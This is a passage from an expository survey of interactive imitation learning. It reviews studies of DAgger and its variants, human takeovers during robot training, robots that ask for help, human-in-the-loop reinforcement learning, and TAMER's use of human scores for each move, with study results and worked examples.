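Some of the same researchers soon found that it is hard for a person to label a physical machine's actions. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed, and the policy chose how fast it moved left or right. After the initial demonstrations, the pilot watched the drone's camera feed and gave the correct command by joystick while the drone followed its own policy.

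The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but had trouble judging how far. A pilot normally adjusts a turn by watching the aircraft respond, but this drone didn't respond to the joystick. The pilot tended to turn too hard, and performance could quickly get worse if the policy copied those turns. The researchers improved the labels by adding a line to the video that showed roughly where each command would take the drone.

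The pilot also took time to react, so if the drone suddenly turned toward a tree, the program would pair the correct command with the wrong image. The researchers therefore let the pilot label recordings afterwards, played at a third of normal speed. They also let the pilot take over or force a landing before a crash, so the data no longer included every state the policy would have reached. The guarantee still holds if the agent can learn a policy that stays within the safe states.

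After three rounds and about a kilometer of flight in a park with widely spaced trees, the drone's policy flew about 50 meters between failures. The pilot had flown more than 220 meters without hitting a tree. Many of the drone's failures had little to do with the labels. About 29% happened because the obstacle was outside the camera's narrow view, and another 32% involved branches and leaves that were hard to see.

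Replay at a third of normal speed triples the labeling time. The table gives labeling times for the game experiments at both speeds, counting every recorded action as a label.

| Experiment | Labels | Time at game speed | Time at one-third speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kart, 5 rounds | 5,000 | 17 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Kart, 15 rounds | 15,000 | 50 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Kart, 20 rounds | 20,000 | 67 minutes | 3.3 hours |
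| Mario, 20 rounds | 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 16.7 hours |

A β above zero gives the person only intermittent control. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) used human labels in a driving simulation and saw DAgger's performance become unstable in later rounds, as β fell. They suspect that the driver felt a lag in the steering and therefore gave worse labels. Their method lets the driver take over completely when the car gets into trouble.

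### Ten people and a cluster of objects

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people teach better by labeling or by demonstrating. Ten students at the University of California, Berkeley, taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster of four. The arm could rotate at its base and extend or retract. An attempt succeeded if the center of at least one object ended up 10 centimeters or more from the centers of the others. The policy was a neural network that used images from an overhead camera.

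Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. Starting from these, they trained one policy with 40 more demonstrations and another with two rounds of 20 labeled attempts. Half the students labeled first and half demonstrated first. To label an attempt, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the robot should have moved at each moment. An overlay on the video showed the size of the movement they indicated.

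With 60 trajectories each, the policies trained on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with labels about 40%. The students also took longer to give the labels than they would have at full speed.

Laskey and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the half-trained robot got into states that needed complicated corrections, such as backing up or abruptly changing direction, while the demonstrations stayed close to the paths the task required. On trajectories held back from training, the label-trained policies had an average arm-extension error of 3.4 millimeters, compared with 2.1 for the demonstration-trained ones. The 3.4 figure has a standard error of 1.0, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The held-back data also included the students' own labels, so inconsistent labeling could have raised the error even if the movements were no harder to learn.

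The second reason is that the students' labels didn't match what they did when they had control. Five of them gave five more demonstrations each and then tried to reproduce their own commands through the labeling interface. The correlation between their labels and their original commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is a serious problem for DAgger, which treats each label as the action the expert would have taken.

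The study is a small pilot on one task, with students who already knew robotics. The students demonstrated with a game controller but labeled with a mouse, so the study compared interfaces as well as methods. Someone labeling with the same joystick they use to drive might do better. The robot also had only two rounds of labels, while the kart needed 15 before it stopped falling off altogether. The experiment shows that after-the-fact labels can be worse than demonstrations, but not how often this happens. The group's later method, DART, does not need such labels.

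### When correct labels don't help

Laskey and colleagues also questioned whether DAgger is needed if the agent can learn complex policies. They generated 100 grid worlds, each with 15 by 15 squares, one goal and some penalty squares. The expert was a program that calculated the best action in every square. With a simple linear policy, DAgger did better than cloning, though neither matched the expert. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, which could represent the expert's policy, the two methods learned equally fast. They stayed about equal when 30% of the labels were random, though both then needed more data.

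This fits the theory, because cloning's T²ε is small when ε is close to zero. But the grid worlds probably favored demonstrations. Each move had a 16% chance of sending the agent to the wrong neighboring square, so the expert was off course much more often than a driver on a clear road, and its demonstrations already contained recoveries. Each attempt also lasted only 30 steps.

They also built cases in which cloning reaches the best policy and DAgger doesn't. In one, an agent has to move a point to a target, and the point becomes four times heavier if it strays into a region beyond the target. The expert uses one linear rule for the light point and another for the heavy one, but the agent can learn only one. The expert's demonstrations stay out of the heavy region, so cloning needs only the first rule and matches the expert. DAgger's early policies enter the heavy region, where the correct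 labels follow the second rule, so the agent learns a compromise between the two rules that works badly.

A second example shows how the method can get stuck permanently. An agent chooses left or right three times, but it can learn only "always left" or "always right." The expert first chooses left, but a quarter of the time it slips onto the right-hand branch. It then chooses left twice more if it is on the left branch, or right twice if it is on the right. Three quarters of the demonstrations are therefore left-left-left, and the rest are left-right-right.

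"Always left" is the better policy: it disagrees with the expert an average of 0.5 times per attempt, compared with 1 for "always right." Cloning picks whichever action is more common in the data, so with enough demonstrations it picks left. But if DAgger starts from a single demonstration that contains a slip, right is more common, so the agent goes right and ends up on the right-hand branch. The expert labels this attempt left-right-right, which adds two labels for right and only one for left. Every later round adds the same labels, so the agent never learns to go left.

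The chance of this is one in four with a single starting demonstration, but only about 0.04% with ten. Collecting more demonstrations at the start is therefore an easy precaution in this example. The result is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which compares the agent with the best policy for the states it visited. On the right branch, "always right" is the best available policy, with ε = 1/3. Laskey and colleagues compare the agent to a racing car that takes a muddy side road and learns to drive well through the mud.

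### Later studies of labeling effort

In *A User Study on Learning from Human Demonstration*, Packard and Ontañón (2018) had 20 people teach a program to solve a puzzle game. Each person used both DAgger and SALT, which hands the person full control when the program reaches an unfamiliar state. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the mental effort at 4.65 for DAgger and 2.75 for SALT. Fourteen stopped training with DAgger because the program didn't seem to be learning, and another four stopped because they were frustrated.

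In this version of DAgger, the person chose a move at every step, but the program sometimes made a different one. Several participants felt that the program was ignoring their choices. The complaint that it wasn't learning was justified, since its performance stayed roughly flat. But DAgger had also done badly on this puzzle in earlier tests with computer-generated demonstrations, so human error can't be the only explanation for the poor results.

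DAgger did better in *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022). Forty-two people used a steering wheel to teach a simulated car to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. The car ended up an average distance of 24.8 from the ball with DAgger and 28.2 with behavior cloning. Workload ratings on the NASA Task Load Index did not clearly differ between the two methods. Participants used the same wheel for labels and demonstrations, which may partly explain the contrast with the Berkeley study.

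The labels still had consistent faults. Some people turned the wheel too far or not far enough, and some reacted too early or too late. Schrum and colleagues had 76 other people label recorded drives for which a program had calculated the right steering, and trained a network to correct each person's habits. In calibration drives, the network reduced the error in the 42 participants' labels by about 38%. With corrected labels, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with ordinary DAgger. Poor labels had therefore limited DAgger's performance, but correcting them took work from many more people.

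Participants also rated the workload lower when the program corrected their labels, even though their job was the same. People seem to find teaching easier when the learner improves. This makes Packard and Ontañón's ratings harder to interpret, because some of the effort people reported with DAgger may have been frustration at its lack of progress.

The time per label depends heavily on what counts as a step. A kart label takes a fifth of a second but covers only the next fifth of a second of driving. In *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), each robot action was a whole skill, such as picking up an object at a certain point. When the robot was uncertain, it showed its planned action, and a person approved it or gave a better one. In a single 45-minute session, approval took 3.7 seconds on average and giving a new action took 7.0 seconds. Including the time for the robot to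 move and for someone to reset the scene, a new action took about 40 seconds, so faster labeling would have saved little.

Some recent systems named after DAgger no longer require a label at every step. In *VR-DAgger* (Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot hand practices alone, and the system then selects the part of each failed attempt where the hand's policy was most uncertain. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset watches that clip and demonstrates a correction. Each correction took about 40% less time than when reviewing whole attempts, and success rates were up to 23 percentage points higher than with behavior cloning.

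*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar approach for robots with many-jointed hands. An operator takes over shortly before a failure and demonstrates the recovery. With the same total number of episodes, either 250 or 300, policies trained with these corrections succeeded more often across four tasks than policies trained only on demonstrations. So even with a large modern policy, data from the robot's own mistakes helped more than extra demonstrations, at least when the person had full control while correcting them. This is evidence against extending the grid-world result to current robots.

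## Taking over only when the robot errs: folding clothes

In a takeover, a person takes control only when the agent gets into trouble. The agent therefore gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, and the machine responds normally to the person's steering. In a 2026 study of a household robot, three rounds of takeovers raised the success rate at folding clothes from 58% to 93%. But someone usually has to watch the robot between takeovers, and watching can take much longer than correcting.

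### A person decides when to take over

HG-DAgger, short for Human-Gated DAgger, leaves the timing to the person. Kelly and colleagues start with a policy cloned from demonstrations, and each round then works as follows:

1. The agent acts while the person watches.
2. When the person judges that the agent has entered an unsafe state, they take control and bring it back to a safe one.
3. The person hands control back, and the agent continues.
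4. The program adds the states and actions from the takeovers to the dataset D and retrains the policy on all of D.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 recorded actions. Each then received 2,000 new labels in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger used fewer in its last round because the car could already avoid unsafe states without help.

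They also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles. A safety driver monitored the car while a second person taught it with an extra steering wheel and pedals. In about a kilometer of test driving, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once. DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little real-car test data to draw firm conclusions.

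Collecting the same number of labels can also take different amounts of effort. DAgger collects 2,000 labels in 2,000 steps, but a person who takes over only now and then has to watch many more steps to record 2,000 corrections. Because that person is responsible for safety during training, Kelly and colleagues warn against relying on takeovers where people can't recognize danger and react quickly.

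A takeover also shows when the person stopped trusting the agent. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same task and measured how much their actions differed, which they call doubt. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, cars that started in states above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per meter as cars that started below it. An agent could use a measure like this to decide when to ask for help.

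### The agent asks for help

If the agent can ask for help, the person doesn't have to watch it. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two tests to decide when to ask.

One test measures how novel the current state is. The program trains several copies of the policy on different random samples of the human data and measures novelty as the variance of their actions in that state, because the copies tend to disagree more in unfamiliar states.

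Novelty alone misses states that are familiar but difficult, such as the moment when a robot has to fit a ring over a peg. The other test therefore measures risk:

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Q is a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will reach its goal after action a in state s, with later success counting for less. The training target for Q is 1 if the state is a goal, and otherwise γ times the estimate for the next state. With γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps from certain success has Q = 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so its risk is 0.39. A distant goal therefore raises the risk score even when nothing is wrong.

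The robot hands control to a person if either novelty or risk exceeds the threshold set for it. It takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below a second, lower threshold. The lower threshold makes each takeover longer but reduces the number of switches.

Thresholds like these are hard to set by hand, so the person chooses a budget, the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 1%, the program sets the novelty threshold so that only 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed it, and does the same for risk. In a simulated ring-and-peg task, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Each was close to the budget, but the total was nearly twice the budget.

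In that task, all the policies started from 30 demonstrations. After training, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behavior cloning. Removing either test reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49.

Hoque and colleagues conclude that the robot's requests were as informative as takeovers chosen by a person. However, in successful training attempts, the person performed more actions with ThriftyDAgger (43.6 on average) than with HG-DAgger (20.3), so the extra data may explain part of the difference. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, the two methods used similar amounts of human control and had similar results. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10.

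### Ten people, three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues then had ten people each look after three simulated robots doing the ring-and-peg task. When no robot needed help, the participants played a card-matching memory game, which stood in for other work that requires concentration. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots, so they couldn't play.

The study also included two earlier methods in which the robot asks for help. In SafeDAgger, the robot asks when it predicts that its action differs too much from the person's. LazyDAgger adds a stricter rule for returning control to the robot, which makes takeovers longer. Each session lasted 350 steps.

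| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed by the robots | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | no game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and people found 58% more pairs. Participants reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two. Hoque and colleagues suspect that watching three robots at once was too hard and SafeDAgger's frequent interruptions were annoying.

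The study measured how well people and partly trained robots worked together, not how well the robots performed alone afterwards. It was also small, and the simulator gave the robots the exact position of the ring. A robot that has to find the ring with a camera may be worse at recognizing when it needs help.

To compare the burden on the person, Hoque and colleagues use the formula

B = C × (L + I)

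C is the number of takeovers per attempt, I is the average number of actions in each takeover, and L is the time, in steps, lost in switching to the robot and back. In the single-robot experiment, SafeDAgger needed 3.89 takeovers and 19.8 human actions per successful attempt, while ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 and 43.6. The burden is therefore 3.89L + 19.8 for SafeDAgger and 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger is easier on the person only if switching to the robot and back takes more than about 8 steps.

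The formula leaves out the time spent watching the robot, so it understates how much of the person's time HG-DAgger takes. HG-DAgger's successful training attempts lasted about 117 steps, and the person had to pay attention throughout. ThriftyDAgger takes less of the person's time as long as each switch uses up less than about 84 steps' worth and the person has something useful to do between interventions.

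### Time in control and time watching

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues taught a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn, and counted both the total steps and those under human control. With HG-DAgger, the car learned to avoid collisions after 560 steps, 223 of them under human control. Their own method, Expert Intervention Learning, which also treats the person's inaction as approval, took 1,120 steps, 311 of them under human control. With behavior cloning, the car still collided after 1,680 steps of demonstrations.

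In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to fold a cardboard box. Their policy had already learned from thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks, but it couldn't fold the box at all. After 10 hours of box-folding demonstrations, it scored only 24%. The robot seemed to have learned the overall task but had trouble with small adjustments along the way, so the researchers switched to takeovers.

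Each round of takeovers produced 1 to 1.5 hours of recordings, including the time the robot worked alone. The person was in control for about 30% of the first round and 15% of the second. The table shows these shares in minutes, alongside the other cases.

| Case | Person in control | Person watching |
|---|---|---|
| Small car, HG-DAgger | 223 steps | 337 steps |
| Small car, Expert Intervention Learning | 311 steps | 809 steps |
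| Three simulated robots, HG-DAgger | 198 steps | 152 steps |
| Three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger | 179 steps | none required |
| Box folding, round 1 | 18–27 minutes | 42–63 minutes |
| Box folding, round 2 | 9–14 minutes | 51–77 minutes |

In box folding, the person had to be present for about three minutes per minute of correction in the first round and almost seven in the second, not counting time spent resetting the scene and retraining. Each correction takes more attention as the robot improves, because the person has to wait longer for a mistake. If we counted only corrections, the teacher's work would seem to have halved between rounds, but the time they had to be present was about the same.

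If robots could ask for help reliably, one person could look after several. If each robot needed help 15% of the time, six would take up about 90% of a person's time. In practice one person could look after fewer than six, because two robots can need help at once. In the study with three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger's requests took up about half of the person's time, and the robots still spent an average of 26 steps idle.

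A robot can also fail to request help when it needs it. In *DADAgger*, Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023) have an expert label only the states where slightly different versions of a policy disagree most. In a simulated walking task, this matched DAgger with as little as a tenth of the labels. But sometimes the versions agreed on a wrong action, so the expert wasn't asked to label that state and the policy could repeat the mistake. When the researchers trained a simulated racing car this way, starting with no data, 30 of the 50 rounds ended in similar failures, possibly because of this problem.

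### Asking for help when the force is wrong

*Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses measured force, instead of disagreement between policies, to decide when a person should step in. The robot inserts USB connectors and power plugs. Its policy predicts both the arm's next movements and the forces on it. If the measured force differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold, the robot stops and a person demonstrates a short correction.

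Across five tasks, two simulated and three real, an average of 98.8% of the alarms were correct. For three other warning signals, including errors in the predicted position, the averages were 73% to 76%. Huang and colleagues chose each threshold to catch every failure, so the comparison only shows which signal gave the fewest false alarms. They used 50 test samples per task, and the same thresholds might miss some failures in a larger test.

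They argue that one person could supervise several robots this way, but they tested only one robot at a time. The signal also depends on contact, so a robot that folds a sleeve the wrong way may detect no unusual force.

### Clothes folding with demonstrations and corrections

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, tested demonstrations and takeovers on a clothes-folding robot. The study came mainly from the PrimeBot Research Institute and Peking University. The robot has two arms on a wheeled base, with 25 control variables. Its policy, XR-2, is a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

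Human operators recorded demonstrations by controlling the robot remotely with virtual-reality equipment, following a standard procedure for each part of a task. The success rate at folding clothes was 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations, 84% with 120 hours and 82% with 160 hours. The 160-hour dataset contained 8,000 demonstrations, so the last 40 hours added about 2,000 without visibly improving the success rate.

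This takes a lot of time and equipment but teaches the robot nothing new. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, point out that every hour of real-robot data requires hardware, an operator and a scene reset. They also list recordings of failures and recoveries among the robot data that remain scarce.

To record takeovers, several robots ran the same policy on complete tasks. When a robot failed or needed a correction, an operator took control, corrected or finished the current part of the task, and handed control back. The robot then continued without starting over, so one attempt could contain several takeovers. The system recorded which parts the operator controlled and which instruction the robot was following, so no one had to annotate the recordings later.

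Three rounds of these corrections raised the success rate from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93%. In each round, Xu and colleagues trained on equal numbers of corrective and ordinary demonstrations so the policy would keep its existing skills. They counted whole trajectories rather than camera frames because long sub-tasks would otherwise dominate the training data.

### Sending corrections to the weakest sub-tasks

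Xu and colleagues also used a formula to decide how many corrections each sub-task should get. Let M be the number of sub-tasks and s_i the policy's success rate on sub-task i, measured in a separate test. The share of corrections for that sub-task is

w_i = w_min + (1 − M × w_min) × (1 − s_i + c)^k / Σ_j (1 − s_j + c)^k

w_min is the minimum share for any sub-task, and 1 − s_i is the failure rate. The small constant c keeps the formula defined when the policy has mastered every sub-task. The exponent k controls how strongly corrections concentrate on weak sub-tasks, and k = 0 gives every sub-task the same share. Xu and colleagues set w_min = 0.05, c = 0.05 and k = 1.

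Suppose a laundry job has four sub-tasks, with the success rates below. The minimum shares take up 4 × 0.05 = 20% of the corrections, and the formula divides the other 80% in proportion to each sub-task's failure rate plus 0.05.

| Sub-task | Success rate | Failure rate + 0.05 | Share of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the basket | 95% | 0.10 | 12% |
| Open the washer | 90% | 0.15 | 15% |
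| Load the clothes | 70% | 0.35 | 28% |
| Fold a shirt | 45% | 0.60 | 45% |

The minimum share also protects against forgetting, since the policy keeps getting new data on sub-tasks it already does well. But it limits how much the formula can favor weak sub-tasks. With ten sub-tasks, the minimum shares take up half of all corrections.

The formula leaves out how long a correction takes. Two sub-tasks can receive the same number of corrections even if one takes an operator ten seconds to correct and the other takes two minutes. The formula also uses failure rates to estimate where corrections will help most, but some failures may have a cause that corrections can't fix, such as a poor camera angle.

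### Why the two results don't show which method is cheaper

Takeovers raised the success rate to 93% starting from the 58% model, which Xu and colleagues trained on 18,695 demonstrations of ten sub-tasks. They didn't apply corrections to the 84% model, so these results don't show that demonstrations stopped helping at 84% and that takeovers then raised the rate from 84% to 93%.

A weaker starting model has more mistakes to fix, so the 35-point gain doesn't show how much corrections would have improved the 84% model. The final 93% is still encouraging because it is higher than any result from demonstrations alone. However, the models differed in their training data, and each round of corrections included further training on ordinary demonstrations. The main text reports no control model that received this extra training without corrections.

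The evidence that demonstrations had reached their limit is also inconclusive. Xu and colleagues argue that the remaining failures occurred in states the robot reached only through its own actions, so more demonstrations couldn't cover them. This fits the theory of covariate shift, but the evidence for a plateau comes from a single larger dataset. Even with 100 test attempts per model, the standard error at 84% would be almost four percentage points, so the tests could have missed a modest improvement between 120 and 160 hours.

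The main text also doesn't report how many hours people spent on corrections, either controlling the robots or watching them. It doesn't give the number of corrective trajectories either, which would help estimate those hours. So readers can't tell whether an hour of takeovers improved the robot more than an hour of demonstrations.

The box-folding study gives some idea of how short a correction round can be, but it used a different robot and task. A fair test would train two copies of the 84% model, one on 40 more hours of demonstrations and the other on corrections from people who spent 40 hours watching and controlling the robot.

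### What to keep from a corrected attempt

A corrected attempt contains both the person's actions and the robot's, but HG-DAgger keeps only the person's. Spencer and colleagues found that this can teach bad habits. The car they trained with HG-DAgger avoided collisions but weaved from side to side, because its new training data consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries. Its steering scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for their own method and 0.0114 for the human driver.

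They also proved that a policy can imitate recoveries well and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the situations that require them. Their method therefore learns from the whole drive. It treats the robot's actions in the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad and its earlier actions as good enough. The program learns a cost for each action in each state, with good-enough actions below a threshold and bad ones above it. During takeovers, the person's action should also cost less than any alternative, which makes each correction a kind of comparison.

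How readily the person takes over also matters. In simulation, a teacher who took over at the slightest problem did more work and kept the car from making useful mistakes, while one who almost never took over gave it too little to learn from. A teacher between these extremes got the best results. These teachers were simulated, though, and could apply their standards far more consistently than a person can.

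*Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether the robot's part is worth keeping, using two tasks, folding a box and putting a jacket on a hanger. People first demonstrated each task with handheld grippers and a headset, which recorded their movements but not the forces they applied. A policy trained on these recordings averaged only 6.8% task progress. An operator then corrected the robot until there were 60 successful attempts per task, retrained it, and repeated the process.

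| Training data | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations and whole corrected attempts | 50.7% | 79.8% |
| Human demonstrations and takeovers only | 47.3% | 69.8% |

Keeping the whole attempt added ten percentage points after two rounds and took no extra operator time. Liu and colleagues ran only 20 test attempts per task for each policy, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They also kept only attempts that ended in success. The robot's own actions in a failed attempt would probably be less useful to imitate.

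After the first round, the robot got further through each task before it needed help, so the second round could correct mistakes that came later. Liu and colleagues expect longer tasks to need more rounds for this reason. An operator who collects all the corrections in one round may therefore get few examples of the final stages.

Allshire and colleagues also kept whole attempts in the box-folding study, but gave the takeovers extra weight. In each round, 80% of the training data came from the previous round, 10% from new takeovers and 10% from the rest of the new attempts. This worked better than whole attempts alone or takeovers alone. With takeovers alone, the policy got worse. They had recorded the earlier demonstrations inside a cage and the new attempts without one, so the policy could use the missing cage as a cue for different behavior.

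Further training on corrections alone also lowered performance in Huang and colleagues' plug-insertion study. Their version of HG-DAgger took a policy trained on 100 demonstrations and trained it further on 50 corrections. Success at inserting a real two-pin plug fell from 68% to 36%. Their own method left the original policy unchanged and trained a second network to adjust that policy's actions. It also smoothed the transition from the robot's movement to the person's correction. This method succeeded 96% of the time with the two-pin plug, but only 22% of the time with a real USB connector.

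### Takeovers combined with practice

Even good corrections have limits if the robot only imitates them. If a person controls the robot slowly by remote control, it will learn to move slowly. Reinforcement learning can improve on the person's performance, and takeovers can help the robot reach its first successes.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which combines the two. A person usually gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the researchers use recorded examples to train a program to recognize success. The robot then practices, receiving a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and a person can take over with a small hand controller. Each training update draws half its examples from the demonstrations and half from the robot's practice.

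The robots learned tasks such as assembling parts of a computer and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, and the robots succeeded nearly every time on almost all of the tasks. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation learning on the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast. They were faster partly because γ makes an early success worth more than a late one.

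The comparison held the human data equal, but the robot trained by reinforcement learning also learned from its own practice. If someone has to be ready to take over throughout that practice, they spend up to 2.5 hours per task, plus the time for the demonstrations and examples of success. This is still small compared with the 120 hours of clothes-folding demonstrations, although HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task and the two studies used different robots.

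The company Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to longer household tasks. Its method, RECAP, described in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), trains a vision-language-action model to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. The training data include demonstrations, attempts the robot made alone, and attempts in which an operator took over.

RECAP first trains a *value function*, which estimates how many steps remain until success. It uses these estimates to judge the robot's actions. Suppose the estimate is 400 steps while a shirt lies crumpled on the table, and 50 steps later it is 330. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its actions were better than expected. If the estimate had risen to 420, they would have been worse than expected.

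The program marks each action as positive or negative on this basis and trains the policy on all of them, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot works alone, the program sets the mark to positive, so the policy produces the kind of action that led to faster progress. This lets the robot learn from bad attempts without copying them. RECAP always marks human corrections as positive, which assumes the operator's actions are good.

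Physical Intelligence's researchers found corrections useful for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot things it wouldn't discover on its own. But they note that a takeover disrupts the task, that even experts vary in how well they correct the robot, and that corrections do little to improve finer qualities such as speed. The robot therefore also practices without an operator. For those attempts, RECAP needs only a success or failure label, and the value function estimates which actions helped.

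## Scoring each move: people who trained a Tetris player

A person who plays a game badly can often still recognize a good move, and evaluative feedback uses this ability. In a 2009 study, nine people taught a program to play Tetris by scoring its moves, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines per game. Teaching this way takes little skill and often less than half an hour, but the person has to watch throughout.

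Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, called their method TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The person presses one key for good and another for bad, and can press a key several times to give a stronger score. The agent uses these scores to learn a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the score the person would give action a in state s. It then picks

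π(s) = the action a that maximizes Ĥ(s, a)

In Tetris, an action is the final placement of a piece. The program describes each placement by a list of numbers, f, that record how it changes the board. The predicted score is a weighted sum of these numbers, w · f. When the person gives a score h, the program adjusts the weights:

w ← w + α (h − w · f) f

Here α is a small step size. When a score is higher than predicted, the update also raises the predictions for similar placements, so the person doesn't have to score every board. If the person presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because the person may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

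The agent doesn't need to try random moves. When the person punishes a placement, the agent lowers its predicted score for that placement until another scores higher, then tries that one instead. This works less well if the person doesn't know that a better move exists.

### Why the agent doesn't plan ahead

In Tetris, keeping one column open can let a long piece clear four lines at once, many pieces later. A program that learns only from cleared lines has to work out which earlier placements made this possible. A person who understands the game can press a key to mark a useful placement as good as soon as the agent makes it. Because the person already considers the future when scoring a move, the agent only has to maximize the person's next score. This is the same as setting γ, the weight on later rewards, to 0.

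Adding up future scores can make the agent perform worse. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, simulated an agent on a grid where the shortest safe route to the goal took nine moves. A program gave it 1 point for each correct move and 5 for reaching the goal, so the route was worth about 13 points. But an agent that keeps stepping forward and back earns a point on every second move. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, these points add up to 1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 50. Q-learning, a standard method that maximizes such sums, performed badly with these scores, while TAMER performed well.

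### Which action the person meant

Tetris pieces fell slowly enough for people to score each placement. The second task in the 2009 study, Mountain Car, was much faster. A car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb a hill, and the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. By the time the person presses a key, the agent has taken several more actions.

TAMER therefore divides each score among recent actions. Let p(x) be the probability density for a reaction time of x seconds. If an action started b seconds before the key press and ended e seconds before it, its share of the credit is

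c = ∫ p(x) dx, from x = e to x = b

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated all reaction times between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. An action that ends just as the person presses the key gets the following credit.

| When the action took place | Time inside the 0.2–0.6 second window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 seconds before the press | none | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 seconds before | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
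| 0.30–0.45 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |

Suppose the model predicted scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 for the three actions that get credit. The weighted prediction is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.25. If the person gives a score of 1, the error is 0.75, and the program adjusts the model's weights using each action's features in proportion to its credit.

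### Sixty-six lines, or half a million

The Tetris trainers didn't know how the program learned, and at least a quarter of them couldn't program. Knox and Stone told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. Each trainer practiced for two runs, and the results come from the third. Most had stopped giving scores by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

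The table compares TAMER with earlier programs that learned from the game alone. The last two programs listed used policy search, which tries many policies and keeps those that score well.

| Method | Lines per game by game 3 | Best average | Games needed for the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy search with a genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
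| Policy search with the cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the agents people trained, and it took none of the trainers' time. If a computer can play thousands of games and count the lines, there is little reason for a person to score the moves. TAMER is more useful when that much practice is impractical, as on a physical robot, or when no one can write down what counts as success. The study doesn't show whether the limit of 66 lines came from the trainers' judgment or from the simple weighted sum the agent used.

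The results were closer in Mountain Car. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 attempts, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of a standard reinforcement learning program, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, the human-trained agents consistently beat the version tuned for 3 attempts. They also beat the version tuned for 20 during the first five attempts, then performed about as well as it did. The five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

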